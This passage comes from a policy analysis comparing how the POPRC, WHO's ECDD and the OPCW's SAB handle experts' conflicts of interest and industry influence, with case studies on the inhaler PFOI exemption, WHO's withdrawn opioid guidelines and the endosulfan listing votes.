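The form also covers the kinds of ties that India and Colombia raised at the POPRC. Its questions on employment and research support extend to any "organization" with an interest in the subject, which WHO defines to include governments and non-profit bodies. Experts must also report expert testimony from the past three years and any position in which they defended a view on the subject. A pharmacologist who heads a society that has repeatedly called for a ban on a drug would have to declare that role. WHO accepts in its guidelines that experts will have opinions, but it treats such a role as a potential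 conflict because the holder might feel bound to defend the society's position.

A WHO officer responsible for the meeting reads the form alongside the expert's CV. If the interests are irrelevant or minor, the officer records that conclusion and WHO can send the invitation. Otherwise, the officer discusses the case with the head of the unit and technical colleagues. They consider how much money is involved, how closely the interest relates to the agenda and whether the benefit goes to the expert or to her institution. In doubtful cases, they should consult WHO's ethics office.

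The staff then have three main options:

- **Participation with disclosure:** the expert takes part fully, and WHO tells the other participants and the public about the interest. The guidelines recommend this mainly for relatively minor interests.
- **Partial exclusion:** the expert stays out of the relevant part of the meeting, the decision or both. WHO may use this option only so that other members can hear from the best-qualified experts.
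- **Total exclusion:** the expert takes no part in the meeting.

As a general test, staff should ask whether a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" might think the interest had tainted the work. If so, disclosure is not enough, and WHO should limit the expert's role or exclude the expert.

Staff must also consider whether other experts with the same knowledge are available. This is sensible, since a committee that excluded the only three people who understood a drug might reach a worse conclusion than one that included them and disclosed their ties. But under this test, WHO may accept larger conflicts when expertise is scarcer. Many of the best-informed candidates for an AI committee would work for the companies under review, so the same test could excuse many ties.

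The procedure also makes it harder to exclude an expert than to include one. A staff member who wants to exclude an expert should always consult a senior manager, usually an assistant director-general. To let the expert participate with disclosure, the staff member needs to consult only the meeting's chair. The staff who make the assessment also belong to the unit that has to fill the seats, so they have a practical reason to accept a good candidate whose consulting work raises a possible conflict. Two recommendations partly offset this: most of the experts should have no declared conflict, and the chair should have none.

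WHO also invites the public to comment on proposed members, a step with no equivalent in the POPRC's rules. WHO staff publish names and short biographies, and anyone can send information about undisclosed interests or biases for at least two weeks. If someone reports a relevant tie, the staff discuss it with the expert, who amends the declaration form. The public sees the biographies but not the declarations, so people can report only what they know from other sources. Senior officials can waive the process.

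At the meeting, the chair reads out a summary of the relevant interests. If nobody else discloses them, WHO's code of conduct requires members to tell their colleagues about their own interests. Members may not speak publicly about the committee's work without WHO's consent, so a member who thought WHO had ignored a colleague's conflict would have trouble saying so in public.

WHO publishes a summary of the declarations and its staff's response to them in the meeting's report. The summary can give amounts as ranges, such as speaking fees of US$1,000 to US$5,000. The completed forms stay confidential, although the Director-General may release their contents if someone later questions the objectivity of the meeting. Staff keep the forms for at least ten years. This is close to what the campaigners wanted from the POPRC in 2008, without exposing every detail of an expert's finances.

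For the ECDD, the summary of declared interests belongs in the report of each meeting. The guidelines require interests to be published when WHO lets an expert take part with disclosure or under partial exclusion, but do not clearly require it for a candidate whom WHO turned down before sending an invitation. A report with few declared interests could therefore mean that the candidates had few company ties, or that WHO had already removed those with such ties.

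### The SAB's duty to tell the Director-General

The SAB's terms of reference have one sentence on conflicts, which requires members to tell the Director-General about any activity that could make them partial or look partial. The OPCW applies the same duty to members of temporary working groups. The terms leave the details to rules of procedure, which the Director-General issues after notifying the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states.

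The duty is wide in that it covers more than ties to companies. A government chemist would have to disclose that her laboratory had developed a verification method the board was assessing, if that work might affect her impartiality or appear to. A member would probably not have to declare a similar tie on the POPRC's form, since a government laboratory is not normally a commercial entity. The difference could matter a good deal, because many of the board's members work for defence bodies.

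The wording is less precise in other respects. The terms set no time period, so it is unclear whether a consultancy from ten years ago counts. They also refer to an "activity", which clearly covers consulting but does not naturally describe inherited shares that a member has never traded, or a grant to a colleague at the same institution. Rules of procedure could fix these problems with a good declaration form, but the terms do not require one.

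The Director-General appoints the members, receives their disclosures and uses their advice. This allows conflicts to be handled quickly and discreetly, but the terms do not require the Director-General to tell the other members about them. A member could argue for a detection technology without the rest of the board knowing that her institute had developed it.

The only sanction the terms name is dismissal. The rules of procedure must include a way to dismiss a member "for just cause" and to report the dismissal to member states "as appropriate". Dismissal is too severe for most conflicts. If a member had once advised the maker of a detector under assessment, the sensible response would be to keep her out of the discussion of that detector but leave her on the board. The Director-General could presumably arrange this informally or through the rules of procedure, but the terms do not mention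 recusal.

### A toxicologist with company ties

Suppose a university toxicologist gave paid advice to a chemical manufacturer three years ago, and her department now holds a research grant from the same company. One of the company's products comes up for review.

As a POPRC member, she declares both ties. The advice counts because it falls within the past four years, and the grant because it supports her department, even if she has never worked on the project. She names the company and says when the advice ended, but doesn't give amounts. Before her appointment, the secretariat could question her suitability, but her government could insist on her until the COP decided. Once she was appointed, the members would discuss the ties in closed session, and the chair would consult the COP's president and the executive secretary. They might well limit her to observer status on that chemical. She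 would keep her vote on all other chemicals, and the public would not see her declaration.

For the ECDD, suppose the product is a medicine. She declares the fee and the grant, with the amount of each, and WHO's staff decide how to handle these interests before inviting her. If she received US$800 for a single talk with the company's scientists and the grant pays for a colleague's unrelated work, they might let her take part and publish the interest. If the company paid her US$40,000 and its grant pays for her own laboratory, they would be much more likely to exclude her. They could also choose another toxicologist.

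Her duty to declare would change slightly if she had advised the company for free. The POPRC's form expressly includes unpaid positions, while WHO's question on consulting concerns payment. A careful expert would still tell WHO about the unpaid advice, because the form's last general question covers anything others might see as affecting her independence.

The outcome is hardest to predict for the SAB. If a state proposed new controls on a chemical that the company makes, and the Director-General asked the board for advice, she should disclose the consultancy because it could affect how impartial she appeared. Whether she should disclose the grant is less clear, unless she works on it. Dismissal would be very hard to justify, because the terms expressly allow members from chemical companies, who are closer to the industry than someone with an old consultancy. Failing to disclose a tie might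 be a better reason to dismiss her than the tie itself.

If she had given the advice five years ago, she would not have to list it under the POPRC's question on past positions. WHO's guidelines go further and do not count interests from before the four-year period as conflicts. She might still mention the advice in answer to the general questions at the end of both forms, although WHO's staff would probably treat it as insignificant. The SAB's terms contain no time limit, so the Director-General would have to judge whether five-year-old advice still mattered.

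She must still declare the grant to the POPRC and WHO because it is current. If it had also ended five years ago, she could answer no to all of their specific questions about ties to the company. So could someone who left the company five years ago after working there for twenty years, as long as she had sold her shares. A fixed period is easy to apply and spares experts from reconstructing their whole careers, but it treats a brief consultancy and a long career the same way. An AI committee with the same rule would not have to ask about a researcher's former employer once she had been gone for four years, however senior she had been.

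The cut-off can also fall in the middle of a review. If the toxicologist joins the POPRC three years after giving the advice, the advice drops out of her annual declaration about a year later, with three years of her term left. Her current grant would still keep her from voting, but a member whose only tie was the consultancy could be an observer when the committee screens the chemical and a voting member when it adopts the risk profile. The COP could avoid this by counting the four years back from the date the committee first takes up a chemical.

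The table compares the rules as written.

| | POPRC | ECDD | SAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What members declare** | Current patents and shares; jobs, paid work and support from the past four years; interests of the partner and employing unit; no amounts | Current investments and patents; jobs, consulting and research support from the past four years; testimony and positions from the past three; relevant interests of family and research unit; amounts | Any activity that may affect impartiality or its appearance; no period in the terms of reference |
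| **Who sees it** | The member's government and the secretariat; the COP, its Bureau and subsidiary bodies where appropriate | WHO's staff see the form; other participants and the public receive a summary of relevant interests | The Director-General; the terms require no wider disclosure |
| **Who decides** | Before appointment, the government, subject to advice from the Bureau and a decision by the COP; afterwards, the chair with two officials for one chemical, and the COP for suspension | WHO's staff, who consult the chair and, for exclusion, a senior manager | The Director-General, under rules of procedure |
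| **Sanctions** | Observer role on one chemical; temporary suspension from some or all work | Participation with public disclosure, partial exclusion or total exclusion; possible loss of future appointments for incomplete disclosure | Dismissal for just cause |

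## How companies take part without holding a seat

A chemical company cannot vote at the POPRC, but its representatives can attend meetings, speak in the debate and join the groups that revise a draft. WHO lets drug manufacturers supply data and make presentations to the ECDD, which then meets without them. The SAB meets the chemical industry at workshops, and its own members may also include company scientists.

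### Observer seats at the POPRC

Trade associations and campaign groups attend the POPRC as observers, as do governments. A body the convention has already admitted only has to register and send an official letter naming its representative, but a newcomer must apply first. For the September 2026 meeting, the Stockholm Convention's *Observers* asked applicants to describe their organisation, its affiliations, its work on the convention's subject and any membership system. It did not ask who funds them, so a patients' group that depended on a drug company's grants could apparently have registered without mentioning the company.

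Registered observers could also join the members for a three-hour online pre-meeting twelve days before the session opened, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Information for participants*. Company staff can attend as part of a government's delegation, as some did with India's.

The 2025 meeting in Rome drew 30 members and 109 observers from 56 entities. The observers included many government officials, so the total does not show how many people came from industry. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin names eight industry associations that spoke, representing makers of fluorochemicals, medicines, aircraft, cars, plastics, medical devices, measuring instruments and chemicals in general. It also names two campaign groups, but no individual company appears as a speaker. The Zambian member, Nosiku Munyinda, said that companies might know more than their associations did.

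When the committee cannot settle a matter in plenary, it usually sends the matter to a contact group. An association can argue over the wording there while members are still changing it, until the committee moves the text to a members-only drafting group.

### An ingredient in inhalers

One item in 2025 shows how much the committee can depend on industry for facts. The treaty's ban on PFOA and related compounds exempts perfluorooctyl iodide (PFOI), which manufacturers use to produce PFOB, a chemical used in making medicines. The exemption can last until 2036 at most, and the committee has to review whether anyone still needs it.

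A Japanese association of fluorochemical producers explained the process and said current technology offered no viable alternative. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations then described the product, inhalers for asthma and chronic lung disease, which companies make using about 15 tons of PFOB a year. The federation estimated that less than six grams of PFOI escapes into the environment and said less than two parts per billion remains in the finished device. It added that work on a replacement was under way and that the results should be clearer by the next review.

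Members questioned these figures. Valentina Bertato of Belgium asked whether the volumes covered all production or only the association's own members. Others asked about workers' exposure and whether any PFOB stays in the medicine. The federation replied that it knew of two companies using PFOB, one for the inhalers it had described and one for cystic fibrosis inhalers, but it was unclear how many companies were involved in the second product. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, said the experts he had contacted knew of no PFOI production in China, although other information suggested otherwise.

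The associations that supplied the figures represented the industries that benefit from the exemption. A few minutes of questions showed that the federation could not describe the whole market. But nobody in the room could test the six-gram estimate, because that would take factory measurements or a regulator's data. An observer from the Netherlands tried to get regulatory data by asking Japan how many permits it had granted for this use and when they would expire.

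Timo Seppälä of Finland, who had already complained that some industry sectors were absent, warned that there might be other producers and users. The committee set up a working group and asked governments and observers to send information by 5 December 2025. The exemption was due back on the agenda in September 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*.

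### What changed in the text

During the week, the secretariat revised the plan for the inhaler review by merging the rounds of comment, removing the outline of the final report and changing the forms for collecting information. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin credits none of these changes to an industry group.

An observer did influence a similar plan for reviewing the remaining uses of PFOS, but that observer was a British government official. The draft plan had two rounds of comment. The official suggested having one, and the revised plan had a single round, open to outside stakeholders as well as the working group.

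Plastics Europe, a trade association, was less successful. It asked the committee to add standard laboratory methods to its list of long-chain fluorinated chemicals, because companies struggle to test for these chemicals. Andreas Buser, the Swiss member, thought this would be difficult and suggested compiling published articles and databases instead. The committee adopted its decision with one amendment, proposed by Xiao on a different matter.

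The aerospace and medical device associations wanted the committee to change how it collects information on uses and alternatives. The aerospace association said the committee allowed too little time. MedTech Europe, the medical device association, asked for clear timelines and for the standard registry numbers that identify each chemical. The committee agreed to revise its information form and invited ideas on involving stakeholders earlier. Several members had asked for much the same things, so the associations may have made little difference to the decision.

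The adopted texts suggest that industry achieved little that week, but this is weak evidence about its influence over a contested ban. Most of the agenda concerned procedures and existing listings, and the only candidates for listing were the brominated dioxins, which nobody makes on purpose or sells. A manufacturer would have much more reason to fight the listing of a profitable flame retardant.

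### How company data become exemptions

Information from companies matters most in the risk management evaluation, the last stage of a POPRC review, because the committee can recommend exemptions for uses of a chemical that appear in the evidence at that stage.

Lawyers tell companies to prepare early. After Norway and the European Union proposed two brominated flame retardants for listing, the National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* advised companies to find out where their products contained the chemicals, identify any critical uses and check whether their data could support an exemption request. According to Norway's proposal, the EU imports between 10,000 and 100,000 tons of one of the two, DBDPE, each year, so many companies could have reason to request exemptions.

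Companies do not always know which chemicals they use. A car has about 9,000 components, and its manufacturer buys most of them from suppliers who buy materials from other suppliers. The European carmakers' association told the committee in 2025 that it had trouble getting information on some chlorinated paraffins, which suppliers have no legal duty to track. An Irish official described a similar problem in the semiconductor industry. Semiconductor companies knew that the committee was reviewing two plastic additives, but a supplier outside the EU told them late that their products depended on these chemicals.

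Several members suggested contacting industry earlier, during the first or second stage of a review, but early answers may be less accurate. The aerospace association said that its internal reviews often find many uses at first and that the number falls as suppliers respond. If the committee relied on the first answers, it might recommend exemptions that nobody needs. Seppälä supported allowing two years for the final stage for some chemicals, which would give companies time to check their answers.

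Companies can also ask their governments to seek an exemption later, at the COP. In 2025 governments reopened the listing of UV-328, one of the two additives in the Irish example, to allow its use in aerospace sealants. When the Kenyan member asked whether the POPRC would discuss the new exemption, the chair, Peter Dawson, said the COP had not given the committee a mandate to do so. An American official told the same meeting that the treaty does not require governments to justify their need for an exemption.

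This gives companies a reason to hold back. A manufacturer that describes its uses to the committee invites questions about alternatives, but it may face very few if it waits and persuades a friendly government later. Some members were unsure whether the gaps came from poor outreach or from companies' reluctance to help a process that might ban what they use. Xiao observed that data are easier to collect once the law requires companies to disclose them. The POPRC can only invite companies to send information, and an AI committee would be in the same position if it could only ask developers for their own test results.

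### The ECDD hears companies before it meets

WHO does not invite industry scientists to the ECDD's meeting, so a manufacturer has to make its case beforehand. Its main opportunity is the critical review, a document that WHO's staff write for the committee on each substance. The procedure below comes from WHO's 2009 proposal for revised guidelines.

WHO's staff gather published studies, send a questionnaire to health ministers and may ask for help from advisers or working groups, including groups with industry scientists. The review should cover 18 topics, and the manufacturer is likely to know more than anyone else about some of them, such as where a medicine has marketing approval or how much of it companies produce legally. The staff must also compare the evidence directly with the treaties' criteria for control.

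Organisations that contributed directly and substantially to the draft can ask to see it and comment on it. A company that supplied clinical trial data could therefore correct the staff's description of its drug before the committee read it. A patients' group that had contributed nothing would have no such right at this stage, even if it knew a lot about the drug's harms.

Two experts from WHO's advisory panels also review the draft and assess the strength of the evidence. The 2009 proposal introduced this check to WHO's drug reviews. The check gives the committee some protection against a one-sided draft, provided the reviewers know enough about the drug to notice what is missing.

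The committee's members receive the finished review at least thirty days before they meet, and WHO posts it online. Anyone who supplies information can ask WHO to keep it confidential, so some of the evidence behind the review may stay private, though the members can still examine it. Without confidentiality, a company might refuse to share unpublished trials, but outside scientists cannot check a conclusion that rests on confidential data.

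A company that dislikes the review can ask to address the committee at an information meeting. It must apply at least twenty days before the committee's session and describe what it plans to present. A company that first sees the review online may have only about ten days to read it and apply. WHO's staff decide who speaks. Committee members can question the speakers and may take the answers into account, but they base their assessment mainly on the written documents.

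WHO has since opened this meeting to a wider audience. For the October 2021 session, Dianova's *44th WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* announced an online information session for individuals, public and private institutions and civil society groups that wanted to present information. The committee's own meeting stayed closed to the public. In 2024 WHO scheduled a public information session for 14 October, the first day of the committee's five-day meeting.

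The ECDD's closed meeting limits lobbying in a way that the POPRC's meetings do not. A trade association at the POPRC can hear a member's doubts in the morning and answer them in a contact group that afternoon. A drug company finishes its presentation to the ECDD without knowing which points the members found convincing. WHO's guidelines also require everyone present to keep the deliberations confidential, so the company's critics cannot find out later whether the presentation changed anyone's mind.

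The guidelines may leave a gap, because their rule against inviting industry scientists does not clearly exclude a trade federation that has official relations with WHO. WHO can invite UN bodies and non-governmental organisations with which it has official relations to observe the meeting, unless the chair restricts a session to members. An invited organisation can also propose a substance for pre-review.

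The pharmaceutical industry was also present when WHO rewrote these guidelines. A working group met in May 2007 with representatives of six governments, three experts and six invited observers. Two of the observers came from the pharmaceutical manufacturers' federation, which later defended the inhaler exemption at the POPRC. Two UN drug-control bodies, the White House drug policy office and a scientific society for the study of drug dependence had one observer each.

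WHO posted drafts for public comment before and after the meeting, so others besides the federation also had a say. The resulting proposal keeps industry scientists out of the committee's meeting, which suggests that the federation either accepted the exclusion or failed to prevent it. The proposal also lets companies request an information meeting and comment on drafts they have contributed to. WHO's account doesn't record who argued for any of these provisions.

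### The opioid guidelines that WHO withdrew

The best-known allegation of company influence over WHO's work on opioids concerns two documents, not the ECDD. In May 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, alleged in a report that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had influenced both. One, from 2011, advised governments on access to controlled medicines, and the other, from 2012, covered the treatment of persistent pain in children. Clark and Rogers said the documents repeated Purdue's marketing claims about the safety of opioids, and that people and organisations with financial ties to the company had helped to shape them.

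Purdue denied the allegations. WHO withdrew both documents later in 2019. It cited new scientific evidence and said the withdrawal would also address the concerns about experts' conflicts of interest, so it did not concede that Purdue had influenced the text.

The ECDD produced neither document, and neither determined whether the drug treaties should control a substance, so the episode is not evidence that a company influenced a scheduling recommendation. But the alleged method would be hard to detect at any of the three committees, because a professional society that receives a company's money can send comments or attend as an observer under its own name. Nobody will connect the society with the company unless someone asks about its funding.

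### The SAB's workshops with industry

In March 2022 the SAB discussed plans for a workshop in partnership with the chemical industry, according to OPCW (2022). It was also planning one on artificial intelligence in chemistry with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, a scientific body. The board was then preparing its report on developments in science and technology for the treaty's five-yearly review conference.

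A workshop suits this kind of work because chemists from a manufacturer can explain how new production methods might make a dangerous chemical easier to produce, without having to defend one of their own products. Few of the board's members come from industry, so it may have had few other chances to hear from these chemists.

A partner will probably have some influence over the topics and speakers, which can affect what a board learns even if every speaker is honest. Companies might be more willing to discuss better detection equipment than weaknesses in their own security. The board could reduce this risk by choosing some of the speakers itself and publishing the programme with the names of any sponsors.

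### What the committees gain and what they risk

The main argument for giving companies access is that they have information nobody else has. At the 2025 POPRC meeting, the International Council of Chemical Associations presented a database in which 4,549 chemicals had been verified as plastic additives in commercial use. Using UV-328 as an example, the council's speaker showed that some of the information on what the additive does, and in which plastics, came only from industry.

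Companies can also tell a committee whether a control is workable. The treaty's controls on medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, apply only to mixtures with more than 3 per cent of these chemicals. Kazuhide Kimbara, the Japanese member, said governments had based this figure on what producers could technically achieve. A much lower limit might have banned products that no factory could yet make purer.

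The same figure shows the risk of relying on producers for information. Alaska Community Action on Toxics, a campaign group, wanted the limit cut from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Several members recalled that governments had chosen 3 per cent to make the ban easier to ratify. To judge whether producers could meet a lower limit, the committee needs information from the producers themselves, who would bear the cost of a stricter one.

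The companies that speak up are also not a fair sample. A manufacturer that still depends on a chemical has a strong reason to send someone to Rome, while one that switched to an alternative years ago has little to gain. The evidence will tend to make substitution look harder than it is. The Alaskan group pointed out that companies already using alternatives could help others to change. The committee could correct some of the bias by seeking those companies out.

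Access is less risky when outsiders can see what a company told the committee. Statements in the POPRC's plenary have the clearest public record, because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin names the speakers and summarises their arguments. It records much less of what individual observers say in contact groups. The Bulletin's *Summary of the 21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) discloses that the convention's own secretariat helped to pay for the coverage in 2025, so this public record partly depends on the secretariat's money.

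The public can read the ECDD's critical review and listen to its information session, but cannot see confidential data or follow the deliberations. A company's private talks with its own government may lead to an exemption at the COP without appearing in either committee's records.

Others can challenge written evidence most easily when it arrives early. During the final debate on the brominated dioxins in 2025, Amit Raj, a member from India, cited studies that were not in the draft and that he had not raised in the contact group. Dawson ruled that the plenary could not discuss them, because the other members had not had a chance to review them. If a chair applied the same rule to companies, a manufacturer could not introduce new figures on the last day and expect the committee to rely on them.

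## How the committees decide and how governments use or reject their advice

A POPRC member with a conflict of interest has one of 31 votes. In the committee's most bitter dispute, over the insecticide endosulfan, no single vote came close to changing the result. A member can have more influence before a vote, by refusing to join a consensus or by drafting the text that others vote on. Governments then decide what to do with the committee's advice, and their delegates can openly defend national industries.

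### What one member can block

Under Article 19 of the Stockholm Convention, the POPRC must make every effort to adopt its recommendations by consensus. If that fails, it can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. When all 31 members vote for or against, a recommendation needs 21 votes to pass. Blocking it would take 11 votes, so a manufacturer that had won over one member would need ten more.

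Fewer votes are needed to carry or block a recommendation when members stay away or abstain, since UN bodies normally count only votes for and against. If 25 members attended and four abstained, 14 votes would carry a recommendation and eight would block it. The African group and the Asian and Pacific group have eight seats each, so either could block a recommendation alone in that vote, though not in a full vote.

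Seeking consensus gives a single member more influence. IISD (2013), which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reported that one member blocked consensus at the committee's 2013 meeting on moving the pesticide dicofol to the next stage. *Stockholm Convention failed to reach consensus on the listing of dicofol* (AgroPages, 2013) quoted a campaigner who said the member was from India and thought dicofol met none of the screening criteria. The committee adopted a decision on dicofol at its next meeting (IISD, 2014), so the objection apparently delayed it by about a year.

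A few members can delay a decision on a chemical for much longer if the others are reluctant to vote. The committee discussed a draft risk profile for short-chained chlorinated paraffins, which factories use in metalworking, at four meetings in a row from 2007 to 2010 without agreeing on a conclusion. Karl Tupper of Pesticide Action Network North America, a campaign group, wrote in *Geneva post-game wrap-up* that China and Japan had opposed the chemicals' progress most loudly and that both countries produced them. But the evidence also had gaps, particularly on toxicity in remote regions, and in 2008 the Japanese member said that science should not be decided by vote. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a member is protecting an industry or has honest doubts.

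WHO's regulations forbid its expert committees to vote on scientific questions. If ECDD members cannot agree, dissenters can have their views and reasons recorded in the report. A member with a conflict of interest can still press for weaker wording, and colleagues who want an agreed text have a reason to give way. If the member dissents instead, governments can at least read and judge the argument, which they could not do from a vote count alone.

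The SAB adopts each session's report under rules of procedure that the Director-General issues. How it settles disagreements matters less than at the POPRC, because the SAB's reports are advice and no treaty procedure depends on its approval. A member with a tie to a company could still get a sentence removed, and readers of the final report might never know.

### How the endosulfan dispute began

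Farmers used endosulfan on cotton, soy, rice, tea and many other crops. It was one of the first chemicals the POPRC reviewed that companies still made and sold in large quantities. Most of the earlier ones had largely gone out of use. India was the largest remaining manufacturer, and its government owned one of the factories, according to Pesticide Action Network North America's *Expert Panel Says Endosulfan Requires Global Action*.

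The European Community proposed listing endosulfan in July 2007. The committee was due to discuss it that November, but much of the data came from a European risk assessment that was not yet public, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *Endosulfan In Stockholm Convention*. José Tarazona, the committee's Spanish member, asked his colleagues to postpone the discussion for a year. They agreed and recorded that this should not set a precedent.

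The postponement gave India's industry its first procedural argument. The Indian Chemical Council, in *Information & comments on proceedings/ deliberations of POPRC-3* (2008), pointed out that under Article 8 of the treaty, the committee must either continue the review if the chemical meets the screening criteria or set the proposal aside if it does not. The council concluded that the committee had no power to defer a decision and that the European proposal had lapsed.

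The council also asked how Tarazona could speak for the European Union while serving on the committee. It complained that Pesticide Action Network had known about the nomination before the European Commission announced it, and saw this as evidence of a "nexus" between the two.

The council's reading of Article 8 was reasonable, but accepting it would have changed little because the Europeans could have resubmitted the proposal. The Centre for Science and Environment records that they did in August 2008. The complaint about Tarazona is harder to dismiss. A member who presents his own side's proposal and then helps to judge it isn't impartial in the ordinary sense, although the committee's form, which focused on commercial ties, would not have revealed a problem.

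S. Ganesan signed the letter as chairman of the council's committee on treaties. He was also general manager of Excel Crop Care, which made about a quarter of the world's endosulfan, according to Tupper's *Dispatch from Geneva 2*. His job there is a good reason to read the letter sceptically, but it doesn't make the legal argument wrong.

### The votes of 2008

When the committee met in October 2008, India and China objected to considering the proposal. Masa Nagai, the convention's legal adviser, said the committee had followed due procedure. The committee, which had decided by consensus for three years, then voted 24 to two to go ahead, with Germany and Sierra Leone abstaining, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

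For the rest of the week, members argued about the evidence. India's member said the proposal lacked data from tropical regions, relied on laboratory studies where field data were needed, and cited unpublished sources. He accused its supporters of having "cherry picked" the data on persistence. He also said the drafting group had ignored studies he had supplied.

Others shared some of these concerns. Sierra Leone's member doubted that laboratory results reflected conditions in the field, and China's said that he could not analyse studies he could not obtain. Before the meeting closed, Japan's member asked for all references in the committee's documents to be publicly available. France's member replied that the European proposal also contained field data that confirmed the laboratory results. He added that the drafting group could not check India's studies because it had only the references.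 The secretariat had asked members in advance to bring the full text of any new study.

Much of the disagreement was about how much proof the committee needed at this stage. Canada's member argued that the committee only had to decide whether the information justified a full review, not yet whether endosulfan was a persistent organic pollutant. On that view, the lack of data from hot countries was a reason to continue, because the data would be collected at the next stage. India's member wanted the doubts resolved before the committee went further.

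By Friday the members still disagreed on every criterion. The chair, Reiner Arndt, suggested trying again the following year. Sweden's member, speaking for several others, asked for a vote instead, and 12 members supported her. India's member objected that the rules of procedure required consensus on matters of substance. He said that the treaty allowed a two-thirds vote on "recommendations", but that this was only a decision to continue the review.

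Nagai answered that the treaty prevailed over the rules of procedure and that the decision was part of the process leading to a recommendation. This seems the better reading, though the text was less clear than his ruling. Arndt himself had asked two days earlier whether the committee should seek guidance from the COP on when members had "exhausted" their efforts to reach consensus. An observer from the United States said the legal issue seemed far from clear.

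India's member had also argued that the committee could not postpone the decision again. If it could neither postpone nor vote, any member could have stopped the review by withholding consensus. The other members were unlikely to accept a reading of the rules that gave every member a veto.

The committee then decided by 21 votes to none that endosulfan met the screening criteria. Germany, Ghana and Sierra Leone abstained, and India and China refused to take part. If all five had voted against, the supporters would still have had 81 per cent of the votes. Sierra Leone's member afterwards suggested secret ballots for future votes, with China's support, but the Czech and Chadian members opposed the idea. A secret ballot could protect an expert who wanted to vote against her government's wishes, but it would also hide the vote of a member with a conflict of interest.

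### Producers under other names

Before the committee's 2009 meeting, Pesticide Action Network and the International Pollutants Elimination Network objected to India taking part in the decision, saying it had a "clear conflict of interest". The committee approved the risk profile by 22 votes to one, with three abstentions. The campaigners reported that India cast the only vote against. India's member asked for the record to show that, in his view, the committee had not exhausted all efforts to reach consensus.

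By October 2010 the committee had reached the last stage, the risk management evaluation, and several people with a stake in endosulfan attended as observers. Tupper writes as an opponent, but the account gives employers that the official badges left out. Ganesan attended for the Indian Chemical Council. Another Excel executive represented a body called the International Stewardship Centre, whose executive director, Chuck Hanson, was a vice-president of Velsicol, the only American manufacturer of endosulfan's main starting material.

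Tirthankar Basu worked for Hindustan Insecticides, a state-owned company that made 1,600 tons of endosulfan a year. Tupper wrote that Basu was an official member of the Indian delegation. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that "an observer from India" twice raised doubts about the alternatives to endosulfan, but it does not name the speaker, so readers cannot tell whether this was a civil servant or an employee of the manufacturer.

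Open debate led to the correction of one doubtful claim. An observer from the International Stewardship Centre said the US government and industry had together concluded that there was too little information to determine whether endosulfan disrupts hormones. An American observer replied that her government was still reviewing the evidence and had made no determination. The correction depended on someone from the US government being in the room.

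The Indian Chemical Council also asked whether a consultant had prepared the evaluation. France's member replied that he had drafted both it and the earlier risk profile, and that he took full responsibility for them. The question was a good one regardless of who asked it, because the drafter chooses which studies to describe and in what order. A drafter with a conflict of interest could therefore affect the result more than a voter with one, particularly if few of the other members knew the subject.

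### How India voted in 2010

India again asked the committee to stop until it had dealt with the procedural complaints. India's new member asked the committee to circulate a dissent that her predecessor had written in 2009. India's position stayed the same under a new expert, which suggests that it was the government's.

The other members disagreed about how strict the recommendation should be. Argentina, Cambodia and Zambia wanted only Annex B restrictions, while New Zealand wanted a ban without exemptions. All four accepted a ban with exemptions, and the first three asked for financial and technical help. The effort to reach consensus thus shaped the recommendation, even though India still did not agree.

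Members first agreed to put the recommendation to a vote, by 17 votes to two, with ten abstentions. They then recommended the ban by 24 votes to none, with five abstentions.

Press accounts disagree about how India voted on endosulfan. Misra, in *India still in endosulfan denial*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, wrote that India opposed the ban and that Germany, Ghana, Nigeria and China abstained. Fruitnet, a trade publication, reported that India abstained along with three other countries. The meeting record shows that 24 of the 29 members present voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against, so India cannot have voted against. If Misra's four names are right, India was almost certainly the fifth abstainer. Nigeria's abstention would be a little surprising, since its member had supported the recommendation during the debate.

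Even if all five abstainers, including India, had voted against the recommendation, it would have passed with 83 per cent. Excluding India's member for a conflict of interest would therefore not have changed the result of any of the endosulfan votes. It might have spared the committee some delay, but it would also have removed the member who pressed hardest on weak points in the evidence.

### The interests that the rules did not cover

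The conflict-of-interest procedure that the committee recommended at the same meeting applies to "Committee members", according to the Stockholm Convention, and separate rules cover invited experts. Neither covers observers, so Basu could attend for India, and Ganesan for the chemical council, without declaring a job or a shareholding to the committee.

The rules did apply to India's member, but probably not to the interest that worried the campaigners. In 2008 he insisted that he was not an interested party, because he represented the Ministry of Environment and Forests and not the Ministry of Industry. The declaration form covers the member's employing unit. The state's pesticide factory was therefore a commercial tie he had to declare if that unit was the whole government, but not if it was only his ministry. His claim to represent a ministry was also hard to reconcile with the rule that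 members answer to the COP.

It would be difficult to treat a government's stake in an industry as a conflict of interest, because the rule could hardly apply only to producing countries. The governments of France, Sweden and the Czech Republic had jointly proposed the ban through the European Community, and members from all three voted for it in 2008. A strict rule would have excluded them too, leaving 18 votes in favour. It might also have excluded members from countries whose farmers relied on endosulfan, and the committee would then have lost much of its knowledge of how farmers used it.

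Disclosure would be easier. The form could ask whether a member's government owns a company that makes the chemical, and the meeting report could name the employer of everyone who speaks for a delegation. Neither step would have stopped India from defending endosulfan, but other members would have known whose interests were involved.

### The listing of endosulfan in 2011

India's economic case was stronger than its attempts to stop the review. Its negotiators said that most Indian states depended on endosulfan and that farmers could not be trained to use other insecticides, according to Misra, who put the size of the Indian industry at US$100 million. The claim about training seems exaggerated. But India also complained that the committee had little or no data on whether some of the proposed alternatives were persistent or toxic. Arndt confirmed that the evaluation only collected information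 on the alternatives and did not assess their risks. Argentina's member added that farmers would need much larger amounts of many of them.

Other governments had weighed the same costs differently. Brazil, one of the largest users of endosulfan, told the meeting that it was phasing the pesticide out. Tupper quoted its representatives citing studies of reproductive and hormonal problems in farm workers. Politicians within India also disagreed. Kerala's chief minister and forest minister had urged the national government to support a ban after aerial spraying of cashew plantations in the state led to reports of severe illness in nearby villages.

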